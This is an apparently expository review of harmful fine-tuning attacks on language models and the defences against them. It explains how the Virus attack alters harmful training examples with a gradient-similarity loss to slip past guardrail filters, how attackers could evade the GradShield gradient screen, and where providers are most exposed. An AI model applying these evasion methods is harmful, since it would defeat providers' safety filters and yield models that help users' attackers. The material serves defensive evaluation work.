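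The weakening also applies only to examples that began as openly harmful and were then revised. Examples that look harmless from the start, such as Qi and colleagues' obedience examples, need no revision and so are not weakened by it. According to *GradShield* (2026), scores from OpenAI's moderation tool could not separate a dataset of this implicitly harmful kind from harmless data. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) ran its own attack datasets through the same company's tool, and most of them had no flagged examples. In one dataset, where 1% of the examples carried the attack, the tool flagged only examples from the harmless 99%.

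*Trojan-Speak* (2026) claims that evasion need not reduce capability either. It reports that models with at least 14 billion parameters kept over 95% of their capability after fine-tuning designed to evade Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that Anthropic places around its deployed models. Capability, meaning how well a model can perform a task, is separate from training effect, so this result does not refute the claim that evasion weakens harmful examples.

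A model trained on harmful examples that have lost their effect may keep all its capability and keep refusing harmful requests. Another model may comply with every request but give answers too poor to be useful. The harmful score would barely reflect that poor quality, because it counts harmful answers whether or not they would work. The maths results in *Virus* are closer to a measure of capability, and they changed by only a few points while the harmful score changed by more than twenty.

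Most research on lost capability concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a deployed model to answer what it would normally refuse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) named this loss and found that such attacks often made the model's answers less accurate. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation from Anthropic, found that the loss shrinks as models improve and advised developers not to rely on it when arguing that a model is safe. Neither result shows whether altered training examples also lose less of their effect as models improve. The experiment with altered examples used a single model of 8 billion parameters, so it provides no comparison across models, but the shrinking jailbreak tax is a reason not to assume that a weakness in today's attacks will persist.

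### Mistakes in evaluating a filter

An evaluator who reports only the leakage ratio may overrate an attack, as the altered examples show. They may also underrate one, because the ratio is a proportion and damage depends on how many harmful examples get through. With the same filter on and 10% of each upload harmful, plain harmful examples gave a harmful score of 3.1 in an upload of 100 examples and 31.8 in an upload of 1,000. A useful test therefore includes the number and percentage of harmful examples that passed, and the harmful score after training on them.

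Results from a single guardrail model may not hold for others. Llama Guard 2 let through 38% of the plain examples here, whereas Huang's group had earlier measured 7.71% for the guardrail model released with BeaverTails. The two tests may have used different examples, and a filter trained on BeaverTails has an advantage on BeaverTails data, but the gap is too wide to treat either figure as typical.

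Measured leakage also depends on the mix of harms in the test. *Poly-Guard* (2025) scored many guardrail models on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how much harmful text a model catches with how often its flags are right. Under rules based on Instagram's policies, the models averaged 0.715 on hate speech and 0.273 on misrepresenting one's identity. They also tended to miss harmful text more than they wrongly flagged harmless text. A provider could halve its measured leakage by testing on more hate speech and less impersonation, without improving the filter.

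The harmful score depends on the judge that labels the answers, often a single automatic one. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight automatic judges to the same 1,040 answers from two open models under one kind of attack. The measured success rates for a model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. A human annotator put them at 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other, which is no real difference. Yet OpenAI's moderation tool rated the second model clearly more vulnerable. Another classifier rated the first more vulnerable, though that gap could have been chance.

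Wan and colleagues traced some of the disagreement to different ideas of harm. OpenAI's tool has no category for misinformation, so it missed most of the fake news. Some of the disagreement came from errors, such as the same tool flagging refusals that mentioned bombs. The success rate also depended on the cutoff. On the same set of 1-to-5 ratings, it was 4.6% when answers rated 3 or above counted as successes, and 1.3% when only those rated 5 counted, the cutoff Qi and colleagues had used in 2023.

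Large differences depended less on the choice of judge. All eight judges scored a second, much stronger attack as succeeding far more often than the first, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 points. The fall from 35.3 to 14.1 would therefore probably hold under a different judge, though its exact size might change. The size is also uncertain because the harmful examples, the test questions and the judge in *Virus* all come from BeaverTails, and the score may largely reflect the kinds of harm that dataset covers.

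Wan and colleagues recommend reporting results from more than one judge and checking the judges against a small sample labelled by people. Reading some of the answers is especially useful after training on altered text, because a model trained on garbled examples may produce garbled answers, which automatic judges can disagree about. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that for some attacks, a positive verdict from a single automatic judge is weak evidence that the attack succeeded.

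Which defence looks best can also depend on what the judge measures. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) compared three ways of preparing a model to withstand harmful fine-tuning. After the attack, the defence whose answers OpenAI's moderation tool rated safest refused only 20% of harmful prompts. Another refused 50%, but the tool rated its answers slightly less safe.

Finally, a harmful score means little without a baseline from harmless data. *Virus* reports a low baseline, between 1.3 and 4.1 depending on the task, and notes that this contradicts earlier reports of serious damage from harmless training. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) have since supported those earlier reports in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They trained two open models on general instruction datasets that contained no safety-related questions, and the share of harmful requests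 that the models fulfilled rose substantially in every case. When they instead trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions, its safety hardly changed, which suggests that the damage depends on how far the new data departs from what the model would have written. The baseline run should therefore use the customer's own harmless examples, since another harmless dataset could give a quite different figure. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that harmless examples that erode safety can also pass the filter, so an evaluator can't assume that the filter has removed them.

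The same experiments show why one training run is not enough. Fraser and colleagues repeated each run five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine random choices during training. In the most extreme case, one model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 on identical data. A nine-point spread could account for the difference between 14.1 and 17.6 in the earlier comparison, but not for the drop from 35.3 to 14.1.

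Commercial services can instead lower the baseline harmful score. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service on the same harmless datasets, the model became less likely to fulfil harmful requests. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards during or after training. An evaluator who used such a service to train only on a filtered harmful upload, and found a low harmful score, could easily mistake the effect of those safeguards for the effect of the filter.

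## What a similarity loss preserves and how much it restores

In *Virus*, harmful examples altered only to pass the filter lost about two thirds of their training effect. To recover this effect, the paper uses a similarity loss, which keeps an altered example's gradient close to the original's. How much this can help an attacker depends on how well gradients predict the result of training.

### Predicting the effect of one training step

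In a model with only two weights, each example's gradient is a pair of numbers. If example A has the gradient (3, 4), a small increase in the first weight raises the loss on A by three times the increase, and a small increase in the second raises it by four times the increase. Training lowers the loss by moving the weights the other way. With a step size of 0.01, one step on A changes the weights by −0.03 and −0.04.

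That step also changes the loss on other examples. If example B has the gradient (4, 3), its loss changes by about 4 × (−0.03) + 3 × (−0.04) = −0.24, so the model improves on B without training on it.

The same calculation works for any number of weights. Write g_A and g_B for the two gradients and η for the step size. When the weights change by a small amount Δ, the loss on B changes by about g_B · Δ, where the dot product means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. A training step on A sets Δ to −η g_A. Substituting gives the first-order rule:

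change in loss on B ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), training on one example lowers the loss on another if the dot product of their gradients is positive, and raises it if the dot product is negative. This rule is approximate because it treats the loss as a straight line, ignoring its curve. The resulting error shrinks with the square of the step size.

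The dot product of two gradients depends on their lengths as well as their directions. Dividing it by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which ranges from −1 to 1. The gradients of A and B both have length 5, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The table shows how one training step on A affects several examples.

| Example | Gradient | Dot product with A | Cosine with A | Change in loss |
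|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 25 | 1 | −0.25 |
| B | (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96 | −0.24 |
| C | (6, 8) | 50 | 1 | −0.50 |
| D | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | (−3, −4) | −25 | −1 | +0.25 |

C has the same cosine as A, but its gradient is twice as long, so its loss falls twice as fast. Gradient similarity therefore measures the direction of a training update but not its size.

In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) used the rule to work out which training examples had influenced a model's prediction. They tested it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Across 100 test images, the predicted and actual changes in loss at each training step had a correlation of 0.978. They used low learning rates, which favour the rule because it is an approximation that holds for small steps.

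Language models need a modified version of this measure. Developers usually train them with Adam, which adjusts each weight's step using earlier gradients, so a step no longer points exactly against the current gradient. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares the gradient of one example with the update that Adam would make for the other. It also uses the cosine instead of the dot product. An example's gradient is an average over the tokens of its answer and tends to be smaller for long answers, so the dot product favoured examples with short answers. Models trained on the 5% of about 270,000 examples that the modified measure ranked most useful for a given task usually beat models trained on a random 5% by 2 to 5 points.

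### Matching the direction of training, not the wording

A similarity loss doesn't directly limit how the text changes. Parts of an altered example can become unreadable, as long as training on it would still move the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the original.

*Virus* prints one example altered in this way, a request for a famous person's home address and the answer to it. Most of the answer is unchanged, but much of the address has turned into unrelated words. Llama Guard 2 classified the example as safe, which is defensible, since the text no longer discloses a usable address. The answer still shows willingness to go along with such a request, and that may be most of what a model learns from a harmful example. We can't tell from a single printed example how typical this is.

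Ordinary measures of similarity would give a different result. A comparison of words would count the garbled address as a change, and a comparison of meaning would count the loss of the answer's main piece of information. Neither would measure whether the example could still weaken the model's refusals.

*Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar argument about images. Comparing two pictures pixel by pixel works poorly because a slight shift that a person barely notices can change many pixels. Comparing them through a second network trained to recognise objects comes closer to human judgement, but it measures how similar the pictures are to that network, not to the model in question. The paper instead defines two inputs as similar if a training step that changes the model's output for one also changes its output for the other.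 This measure uses gradients of the output, while the one in *Virus* applies the same reasoning to gradients of the loss.

In one example, Xia and colleagues looked for training data that would help a model answer a question in Bengali about a given passage. Methods based on word frequency or on the model's internal representations picked other Bengali examples, including one about hate speech. The gradient method picked an English example that also involved answering a question about a passage.

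Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested the difference more systematically in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*. They sorted a pool of training data into ten groups by distance from a target task, trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each group, and measured its loss on examples of the task. When they used gradients to measure distance, the loss rose steadily from the nearest group to the farthest. When they used the model's internal states or sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), distance predicted the loss poorly, and the farthest group sometimes produced the lowest loss.

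However, Nayak and colleagues also found that a lower loss did not reliably mean better performance. On four of the five tasks, the group nearest by sentence embedding produced a better model than the group nearest by gradient, despite a much higher loss. The same caution applies to similarity losses, because a harmful score measures what the model does. An attack that preserves the gradient almost perfectly could still change the score more or less than we would expect from the gradient.

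### Earlier uses of gradient matching

Attackers had already matched gradients in image recognition. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) wanted a classifier to mislabel one particular picture, such as a picture of an otter. Adding the otter to the training data under the wrong label would easily work, but a person checking the data would notice. The researchers instead made small changes to other, correctly labelled pictures until their combined gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the mislabelled otter. Altering 0.05% of ImageNet's more than one million training pictures was enough to make a newly trained model misclassify the target 80% of the time.

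To explain why this works, Geiping and colleagues proved that if the two gradients stay aligned throughout training and the steps are small enough, ordinary training on the altered pictures also lowers the attacker's loss until it levels off. They call the lasting alignment their strongest assumption, because they matched the gradients at only one set of weights. In their measurements, the average alignment did stay positive throughout training on the altered data. On clean data it was negative, so normal training worked against the attacker.

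*What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) applied the idea to harmful fine-tuning, but selected examples without altering them. The researchers searched harmless datasets for the examples closest to known harmful ones, by gradient or by internal representation. A hundred examples chosen this way damaged a model's safety about as much as a hundred harmful examples, and far more than a hundred harmless examples chosen at random.

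Text is harder to alter than pictures, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but has to replace a word with another word, and the result may read as nonsense. But *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching* (2025) describes a legitimate use of gradient matching that produces a small set of readable synthetic examples with nearly the same gradient as a real dataset. A provider that rejects garbled text might catch examples like the one printed in *Virus*, but it shouldn't assume that every example with a matched gradient will look garbled.

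### How much of the harm came back

Huang's group tested the similarity loss in the same experiment. The search now scored each edit both on getting the text past the filter and on keeping its gradient close to that of the joined original. All 50 examples still passed the filter. Their gradient similarity rose from 0.826 to about 0.98, and the harmful score after training rose from 14.1 to 31.3.

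The similarity loss should be judged against the score of 35.3 that the joined originals produced with the filter off. Altering them only to pass the filter lowered that score by 21.2 points, and adding the similarity loss restored 17.2 of those points, or about 81%. The score was still well below the 55.8 for plain harmful examples without a filter, because the similarity loss pulled the altered examples toward the joined versions and so could not undo the effect of joining.

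The 81% is imprecise because it comes from single training runs. The recovery from 14.1 to 31.3 is about nine times the chance error, so it is very unlikely to be luck. The remaining gap of four points is only about twice the chance error, and variation between training runs could explain it. The similarity loss may therefore have restored almost everything the alteration removed, or somewhat less than four fifths of it.

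The researchers also changed how much weight the search gave to each goal.

| Emphasis of the search | Gradient similarity | Leakage ratio | Harmful score | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 1.000 | 44% | 14.0 | 30.1% |
| Almost all on similarity | 0.997 | 66% | 21.9 | 30.7% |
| Slightly more on passing | 0.984 | 100% | 30.4 | 29.6% |
| More again on passing | 0.981 | 100% | 31.3 | 30.4% |
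| Passing only | 0.826 | 100% | 14.1 | 27.1% |

The harmful score was about the same whether the only goal was similarity or passing the filter. When it was similarity, each example kept its effect, but the filter removed more than half of them. All the examples reached training when the only goal was passing, but the model learned little from them.

The difference is clearer per example. Dividing the score's rise above the baseline of 4.1 by the number of harmful examples that passed the filter gives between 0.45 and 0.54 points per example for each of the first four rows, and 0.2 for the last. In the first four rows, the score rose mainly because more examples reached training. The examples lost most of their effect somewhere between a similarity of 0.98 and one of 0.83, but the experiment has no results in that range, so we can't tell whether they lost it gradually or suddenly.

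Scores were also higher with the similarity loss than with unaltered examples in every other condition the researchers tried. The difference was largest in uploads where 20% of the examples were harmful, which scored 48.0 with the similarity loss and 26.2 with unaltered examples. With the similarity loss, the score was 23.0 on the film-review task, compared with 13.4 for unaltered examples, and 21.2 on the news task, compared with 13.9.

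An attacker could also do as much harm without the similarity loss by uploading more examples. Plain harmful examples in an upload of 1,000 gave a score of 31.8, almost the same as the 31.3 from an upload of 500 with the similarity loss. The similarity loss also helped less in large uploads. It roughly doubled the increase over harmless data at 500 examples, but at 1,000 it made that increase only about 40% larger, for a score of 42.6.

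However, the provider's filter would flag dozens of examples in a file of a hundred plain harmful ones, and it flags none of the altered examples. If the provider deletes flagged examples and trains on the rest, the similarity loss lets the attacker use somewhat less data. But a provider that rejects suspicious files would stop the attack with plain examples entirely, so the similarity loss could be what makes an attack possible.

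Cost is not much of an obstacle. Altering one example took about 16 minutes on a high-end graphics processor, and Huang's group estimates that altering all 50 would cost about $34.

The harmful score is again a poor measure of answer quality. *Virus* includes one reply from a model trained on these examples, to a question about selling illegal drugs. The model declines to help, then answers anyway in partly garbled language.

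### Whether the gradient explains the weakening

Huang's group attributes the initial weakening to the change in gradient, and the recovery supports this. But the size of the weakening is hard to derive from the figures. Under the first-order rule, one step on an altered example should reduce the loss on the original example 82.6% as much as a step on the original would, if the two gradients are equally long. That is a shortfall of 17%, whereas the harmful score lost 68% of its rise above the baseline.

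The maths problem shared by both versions could account for much of the difference, because its contribution to the starting gradient stays the same when the harmful text changes. In a two-dimensional example, where the first number represents the maths and the second the harm, the original has the gradient (1, 1). Removing the harmful part entirely would leave (1, 0), which still has a cosine of 0.71 with the original. A cosine of 0.826 corresponds to about (1, 0.19), with four fifths of the harmful part gone, and a cosine of 0.98 corresponds to about (1, 0.67).

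This calculation assumes that the two parts contribute equally and at right angles, which nobody has measured. In the experiment, the examples kept about 32% of their effect without the similarity loss and 87% with it, both more than the calculation predicts. The calculation still makes the figures in *Virus* less puzzling, because the cosine for the whole example can stay fairly high even when most of the harmful part is lost. Comparing gradients for the harmful text alone would be a better test.

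Errors can also build up, so a small mismatch at the start of training could become a large difference by the end. The rule describes a single step, and the model in this experiment took about 2,000. At a cosine of 0.826, the part of each step perpendicular to the original's direction is 56% as long as the step, compared with 20% at a cosine of 0.98. These sideways movements carry the model to weights where the two gradients may differ even more. The similarity of the examples altered only to pass the filter did fall during training.

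The similarity loss matches gradients only at the model's starting weights, so it works well only if the gradients stay similar as the weights change. Huang's group argues that they do, under the heading "First step gradient matching is stronger than you think". It cites the search with similarity as its only goal, where the cosine hardly changed during training. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search started from the original text, which already matches itself perfectly, so no edit could raise the similarity. Its results had a similarity of 1.000 and the same leakage ratio as the originals. They were probably the originals or very close to them, and a text's gradient matches itself at any weights. A more useful test would track, during training, the examples that passed the filter with a similarity of 0.98.

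Other studies differ on how useful the starting gradient is. *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching* matches gradients only at the pre-trained weights, partly because fine-tuning is short and changes a model less than pre-training does. The paper proves that training on the synthetic text ends close to where training on the real data would. When Xia and colleagues chose data using gradients from a model that had not yet begun fine-tuning, their average score on three benchmarks was 46.2, against 46.0 for a random choice. Using gradients from four points during a short trial run raised the average to 49.3. They suggest that gradients change a lot early in fine-tuning. Their task was harder in one respect, because they compared unrelated examples. An altered example shares most of its words with the original, so the two gradients may change together.

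The cosine is an imperfect guide to the harmful score for two further reasons. First, *Virus* compares plain gradients but trains the model with a version of Adam, so the similarity of the actual weight changes could be higher or lower than the cosine. Second, the harmful score counts whole answers. A model can move much closer to complying with a question and still refuse it, and a little more training can then make it comply. A modest shortfall in training could therefore reduce the number of harmful answers greatly or hardly at all.

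A simpler explanation for the recovery is that the similarity loss discourages large edits. If it left more of the harmful text intact, the examples would keep more of their effect even if matching the gradient wasn't what mattered. Researchers could test this by replacing the similarity loss with a limit on the number of changed words and comparing the harmful scores. The main experiments in *Virus* include no such comparison. Under either explanation, examples can pass a filter with most of their effect intact, so someone judging the filter doesn't need to know which is right. But a provider who wants to detect these examples does, because a detector based on gradients would only help if gradients track the harm.

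### What the attack needs and whether it would transfer

To calculate the similarity loss, an attacker needs the weights of the model the provider will train. The search in *Virus* also used the weights of the filter. Huang's group had both sets of weights, but tested the attack on only one model and one filter, and not on any commercial service. No other group appears to have published a replication, or a test on a model whose weights the attacker had not used.

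An attacker without access to the provider's model would have to prepare examples on another model and hope they transfer. Results from related work are mixed. Xia and colleagues used gradients from Llama-2-7B to choose training data for Mistral-7B, a model from another company. On a multilingual question-answering benchmark, Mistral scored 61.7 with this data, 60.3 with data chosen using its own gradients and 56.9 with random data. They explain that the choice of data transfers when the dot products between examples are roughly the same in both models.

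The data in that experiment was ordinary text, which different models probably learn from in similar ways. An altered example may contain odd strings of words selected for their effect on one model's weights. The pictures in *Witches' Brew* are a closer comparison, because the researchers also fitted them to a particular model. On a demanding benchmark, the attack worked 45% of the time on the type of network used to prepare the pictures, 36% on a similar type and 8% on a less similar one. But when Geiping and colleagues prepared the pictures on all three types, the success rate on the least similar type rose to 35%. They also uploaded altered pictures to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose models they could not inspect. The false label was the model's top prediction in one run out of five, and among its top five predictions in every run.

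For fine-tuning, the examples would have to transfer to both an unknown filter and an unknown model. Examples optimised against one guardrail model have transferred poorly to another. Examples that transfer to the filter but not to the model would get past the filter but do little damage. Nobody seems to have measured how often an example transfers to both.

A provider is most exposed to this attack if it fine-tunes a freely downloadable model and screens uploads with a freely downloadable guardrail model, because an attacker can then recreate nearly the whole experiment. Additional private safety training would make the attacker's copy of the model less accurate, and a private filter would deny the attacker access to the filter, which the search also needs. How much protection either step gives is unknown, and the results with pictures are a reason not to rely on secrecy alone.

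## Screening examples by their effect on the model

An attacker who uses a similarity loss relies on gradients to predict how training on an example will affect the model. A provider can make the same prediction for each uploaded example and remove the ones most likely to make the model less safe, even when their text looks harmless. The provider always has the model's weights, which many attackers lack. *GradShield*, published in May 2026 by a group based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, describes such a screen in detail.

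### Measuring harm by leaving an example out

*GradShield* starts from an ideal measure of harm. The provider trains the model on the whole upload and tests how safely it responds to a set of harmful questions. It then trains a fresh copy without one example, x, and repeats the test. The harmfulness of x is the difference between the two results:

harmfulness of x = safety after training without x − safety after training with x

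A positive number means the model would have been safer without x. Both terms are averages over the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Scoring every example in an upload of 1,000 would take at least 1,001 training runs, which no provider could afford.

The paper replaces this measure with an estimate based on the first-order rule, using the gradient of a safety score S in place of a second example's gradient. One step on x then lowers S by about η (g_x · g_S), where η is the step size, g_x is the gradient of the loss on x after any adjustment the training method makes to it, and g_S is the gradient of S. The researchers prove that the leave-one-out difference is roughly the average of this quantity over the weights the model passes through during training. The error grows with the number of steps and the square of the step size, so the estimate suits short training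 with small steps.

Suppose a model has only two weights, the gradient of its safety score is (1, 2) and the step size is 0.01.

| Example | Gradient of its loss | Dot product with (1, 2) | Change in S after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | (3, 1) | 5 | −0.05 |
| Summary of a conversation | (2, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal of a harmful request | (−1, −1) | −3 | +0.03 |

A step on the harmful answer changes the weights by −0.03 and −0.01, so S changes by 1 × (−0.03) + 2 × (−0.01) = −0.05. If the provider leaves this example out, S ends up 0.05 higher. This difference is the step size times the dot product. The step size is the same for every example, so the provider can rank examples by dot product alone and remove the harmful answer first.

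In practice, the screen takes two shortcuts. It calculates the gradients only at the model's starting weights, and it measures safety on a single harmful question. The choice of question seems to matter little, since scores based on one question had a correlation of 0.92 with the average over nine others.

The safety score also has to stand in for a real safety test, because a real test counts refusals, and a count has no useful gradient when it jumps from one whole number to the next. The researchers instead look at the first word of the model's reply to the harmful question, which is the part of a reply that harmful training is known to change first. Before choosing a word, the model gives every candidate a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the word more likely. The score is the logit of "I", which usually begins a refusal such as "I cannot", minus the logit of "Sure", which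 begins an agreement to help. Before fine-tuning, two Llama models favoured "I" for every harmful question in the test. After 10 to 25 training steps on data that included harmful examples, they favoured "Sure" almost every time.

### Choosing a cutoff and retraining

The provider first trains the model on all the uploaded data and runs its usual safety test. If the model passes, the customer gets it without the provider scoring any examples. If it fails, the provider scores the examples, removes those above a cutoff and trains a fresh copy on the rest. It then tests whether the new model is both safe and good at the customer's task. The provider lowers the cutoff if the model is still unsafe and raises it if the model has become less useful. If no cutoff works within a set number of rounds, the provider rejects the upload.

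A fixed cutoff would suit some customers' data and not others', so the screen calculates its cutoff from the scores. If the scores form a single cluster, the cutoff is the mean plus two standard deviations. Suppose nine of ten examples score 0 and one scores 5. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the cutoff is 3.5 and the screen removes the high-scoring example. But if five of the ten score 5, the cutoff rises to 7.5 and the screen removes nothing. The screen therefore also fits two overlapping clusters to the scores. If two clusters fit much better than one, it sets the cutoff near the top of the lower cluster.

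### How well the screen worked

Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers fine-tuned it on 1,000 conversations with summaries, plus 100 harmful examples of one of three kinds. They measured attack success as the share of 100 harmful test questions that the model answered without a stock refusal phrase.

| Defence | Openly harmful answers | Milder toxic dialogues | Obedience examples |
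|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| No defence | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 75% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| Added safety examples | 93% | 0% | 8% |
| *GradShield* | 1% | 6% | 1% |

Llama Guard did almost as well as the gradient screen against openly harmful answers. But on the obedience examples, whose text isn't harmful, Llama Guard left attack success at 53%, while the gradient screen cut it to 1%, averaged over five runs. On the milder dialogues, adding safety examples to the training data led to lower attack success than the gradient screen did, but with 100 test questions a gap of a few points could be chance.

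Attack success was 6% on the milder dialogues and 7% in a test with reworded harmful answers, so the abstract's claim that it was consistently below 6% is slightly too generous. The largest exceptions were uploads with a high share of harmful examples. One round of removal was enough when 10% or 30% of the data was harmful. At 50%, attack success was 26% after one round and 1% after two. At 90%, it was 95% after one round and still 25% after two, though a provider with a strict safety test would reject that last model anyway.

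The screen did little harm to performance on the customer's task. Fine-tuning raised the summarisation score from 0.34 to 0.53, both with and without the screen. On four other tasks, covering news, maths and science questions, results with the screen ranged from three points lower to four points higher than without a defence, and attack success was at most 5%. The screen also kept attack success to 1% or less on three other open models.

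Scoring the data takes about as long as one pass of training, which the researchers call 25% extra for a job with four passes, but that figure leaves out retraining. A job that fails the first safety test needs four passes on the full data, then one for scoring, then almost four on the remaining data, so it takes more than twice the usual compute. Each further round adds nearly four passes. Jobs from honest customers need almost no extra compute if the model passes the first test. The researchers expect attackers to pay for the retraining they cause, but this depends on how the provider bills.

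### Tracing harmful behaviour to harmless-looking data

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) used gradients on a harder problem, emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code can start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The code examples contain no abuse or criminal advice for a guardrail model to flag.

The researchers took 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. They also collected harmful answers from two models that had been trained on the insecure code. They then scored each code example by how similar its gradient was, on average, to the gradients of those answers.

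They summarised the results with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. If two insecure examples score 0.9 and 0.4 and two secure ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the insecure example scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5, and perfect separation 1.

The AUC was 0.865 on a Mistral model and 0.604 on a Qwen model. Even at 0.865, the filter would be rough. If the scores of secure and insecure examples followed bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that removed 5% of the secure examples would catch just under half of the insecure ones.

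The result also has limited use for screening, because a provider deciding whether to train on an upload has only the model as it was before training. When Reddy and colleagues calculated the gradients on the same two models before the insecure-code training, the AUC fell to 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen, both close to chance. For this kind of harm, gradients could help trace the cause after training but would have given little warning.

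*GradShield* found the reverse with its own harmful data. Its scores separated harmful from harmless examples when computed with the original safety-trained model, but not after that model had been trained on harmful data. The difference may come from how directly the examples affect refusals. Training on an answer to a criminal question immediately affects the first word of similar answers, while insecure code is linked only indirectly to harmful advice. In any case, a provider that lets customers fine-tune a model repeatedly should score new uploads with its own original model, since an earlier upload may have damaged the customer's copy.

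Reddy and colleagues also built a practical filter for ordinary training data. They scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, by how closely their gradients matched those of known unsafe answers, and removed the highest-scoring 20%. To save time, they used a small 0.6-billion-parameter model, calculated gradients only for its last four blocks of layers, and compressed the results. Processing the whole dataset took about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors.

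They then trained three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters and attacked them with a jailbreak that adds a computer-optimised string to each harmful question. Removing the 20% lowered the attack's success rate from 47.7% to 37.0% on Qwen, from 38.0% to 30.3% on Llama and from 48.3% to 41.3% on Olmo. Removing the 20% whose text a language model judged least safe barely changed the success rates. Performance on other tasks mostly stayed about the same. Scores from a small model can therefore help protect larger ones, although most of the vulnerability remained.

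The cutoff matters here too. On Llama, removing 40% of the data instead of 20% brought the attack's success back up to 39.0%, slightly above the figure for the full dataset. Filtering by gradient scores can also remove examples that look useful for safety. The filter removed 39% of a subset that includes refusals of harmful requests, and one of the removed examples shown in the paper is a plain refusal. An honest customer with a million general examples might accept losing a fifth of them, but one with a small dataset written for a single task might not.

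### Would similarity-loss examples stand out?

If training on a harmful example would lower the safety score, training on a version altered with a similarity loss should lower it too. An attacker who hides the harmful text from a guardrail model this way would then preserve the effect that a gradient screen measures.

Examples altered only to pass a text filter should score lower, because they have lost much of their harmful effect. In the earlier two-number illustration, they kept about a fifth of the harmful part of the gradient, compared with two thirds for examples made with a similarity loss. A screen that measured only this part would rank examples by how much harm they could still do. Attackers would find it harder to pass both this screen and a text filter, since edits that satisfy one would tend to fail the other.

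No published experiment appears to have tested this reasoning by running *GradShield* or a similar screen on examples made with a similarity loss. *Virus* compared the gradients of its altered examples with those of harmful text joined to a harmless maths problem, but nobody has shown that the joined examples themselves would stand out. Their answers open with harmless text, so they may shift the first word of a reply from "I" to "Sure" less than plain harmful answers do. Before relying on the screen, a provider would need to score plain harmful, joined and altered examples and compare the results with scores for the customer's harmless data.

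### Attackers can adapt to this screen too

An attacker who knows about the screen can also try to lower the score it gives an altered example, and high similarity to the original harmful example doesn't rule this out. A cosine of 0.981 between the two examples' gradients corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees. If the original's gradient is 80 degrees from the direction the screen treats as harmful (a cosine of 0.17), the altered gradient could be anywhere from 69 to 91 degrees from that direction. At 91 degrees, the screen would rate the altered example as slightly good for safety.

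A random change of 11 degrees would hardly affect the score, because in a space with billions of dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one. The danger comes from an attacker who chooses the change to evade the screen, who would need to know the provider's model and how the provider measures safety.

Defenders can reply that the attacker's goals now conflict, because any example that passed a perfect measure of training's effect would also be harmless. An attacker gains only where the score differs from the real effect. *GradShield* leaves several such gaps because its score uses only one question, one word of the reply and the starting weights. The paper tested one gap by making every harmful answer begin with "I can help with this", so that the first word matched that of a refusal. Attack success was 100% without the screen and 7% with it.

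That is encouraging, but the researchers chose a single change in advance and did not search for examples that the screen would miss. Kanwat's retrained guardrail model also resisted prepared attacks but not a search that used its scores, so gradient scores should stay private too. The screen helps keep them private because it can delete examples without telling the attacker and return a safe model. The attacker then learns only that the attack failed, and only after a full training job. A provider could also change the probe questions from job to job, although *GradShield* does not test whether this makes evasion harder.

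### Harmful updates in unguarded directions

A gradient screen compares examples with one direction or a few. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) argue that models have so many weights that harmful training can always get around any limited set of guarded directions. In eight runs on harmful data, they confined the weight changes to a narrow, randomly chosen set of possibilities. The harmful score rose above 65 every time, and the weight changes from different runs were almost perpendicular to one another, with cosines below 0.01.

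Their mathematical proof shows only that a randomly chosen set of weight changes almost always contains some way to reduce the loss on harmful examples, at least slightly. It can't show that training will produce a harmful model, so the evidence for that claim is the eight runs. The runs do show that guarding one direction can't cover every route. If eight updates are perpendicular to one another, at least one of them must have a cosine of no more than about 0.35 with any direction the provider picks.

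Lu and colleagues also limited how far the weights could move from the safety-trained model. The harmful score still rose from 8 to 73 over 540 training steps, while the distance from that model stayed almost the same.

These experiments test defences that let the model train on harmful data but try to restrict what it learns. A data screen instead removes the harmful examples before the final training run, so the model can't learn from them in some other way. A customer who controls only the data also can't choose which weight changes the provider allows. The plain harmful examples in these experiments might well have scored high on a gradient screen, regardless of how the model later learned from them.

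The argument still matters for examples designed to evade the screen. If many different weight changes can make a model harmful, some examples may push it in a harmful direction that a single probe question barely detects. Several varied questions would cover more directions but, by this argument, never all of them. Lu and colleagues instead propose changing the training method to keep the model's final internal state on a few harmful questions close to where it started.

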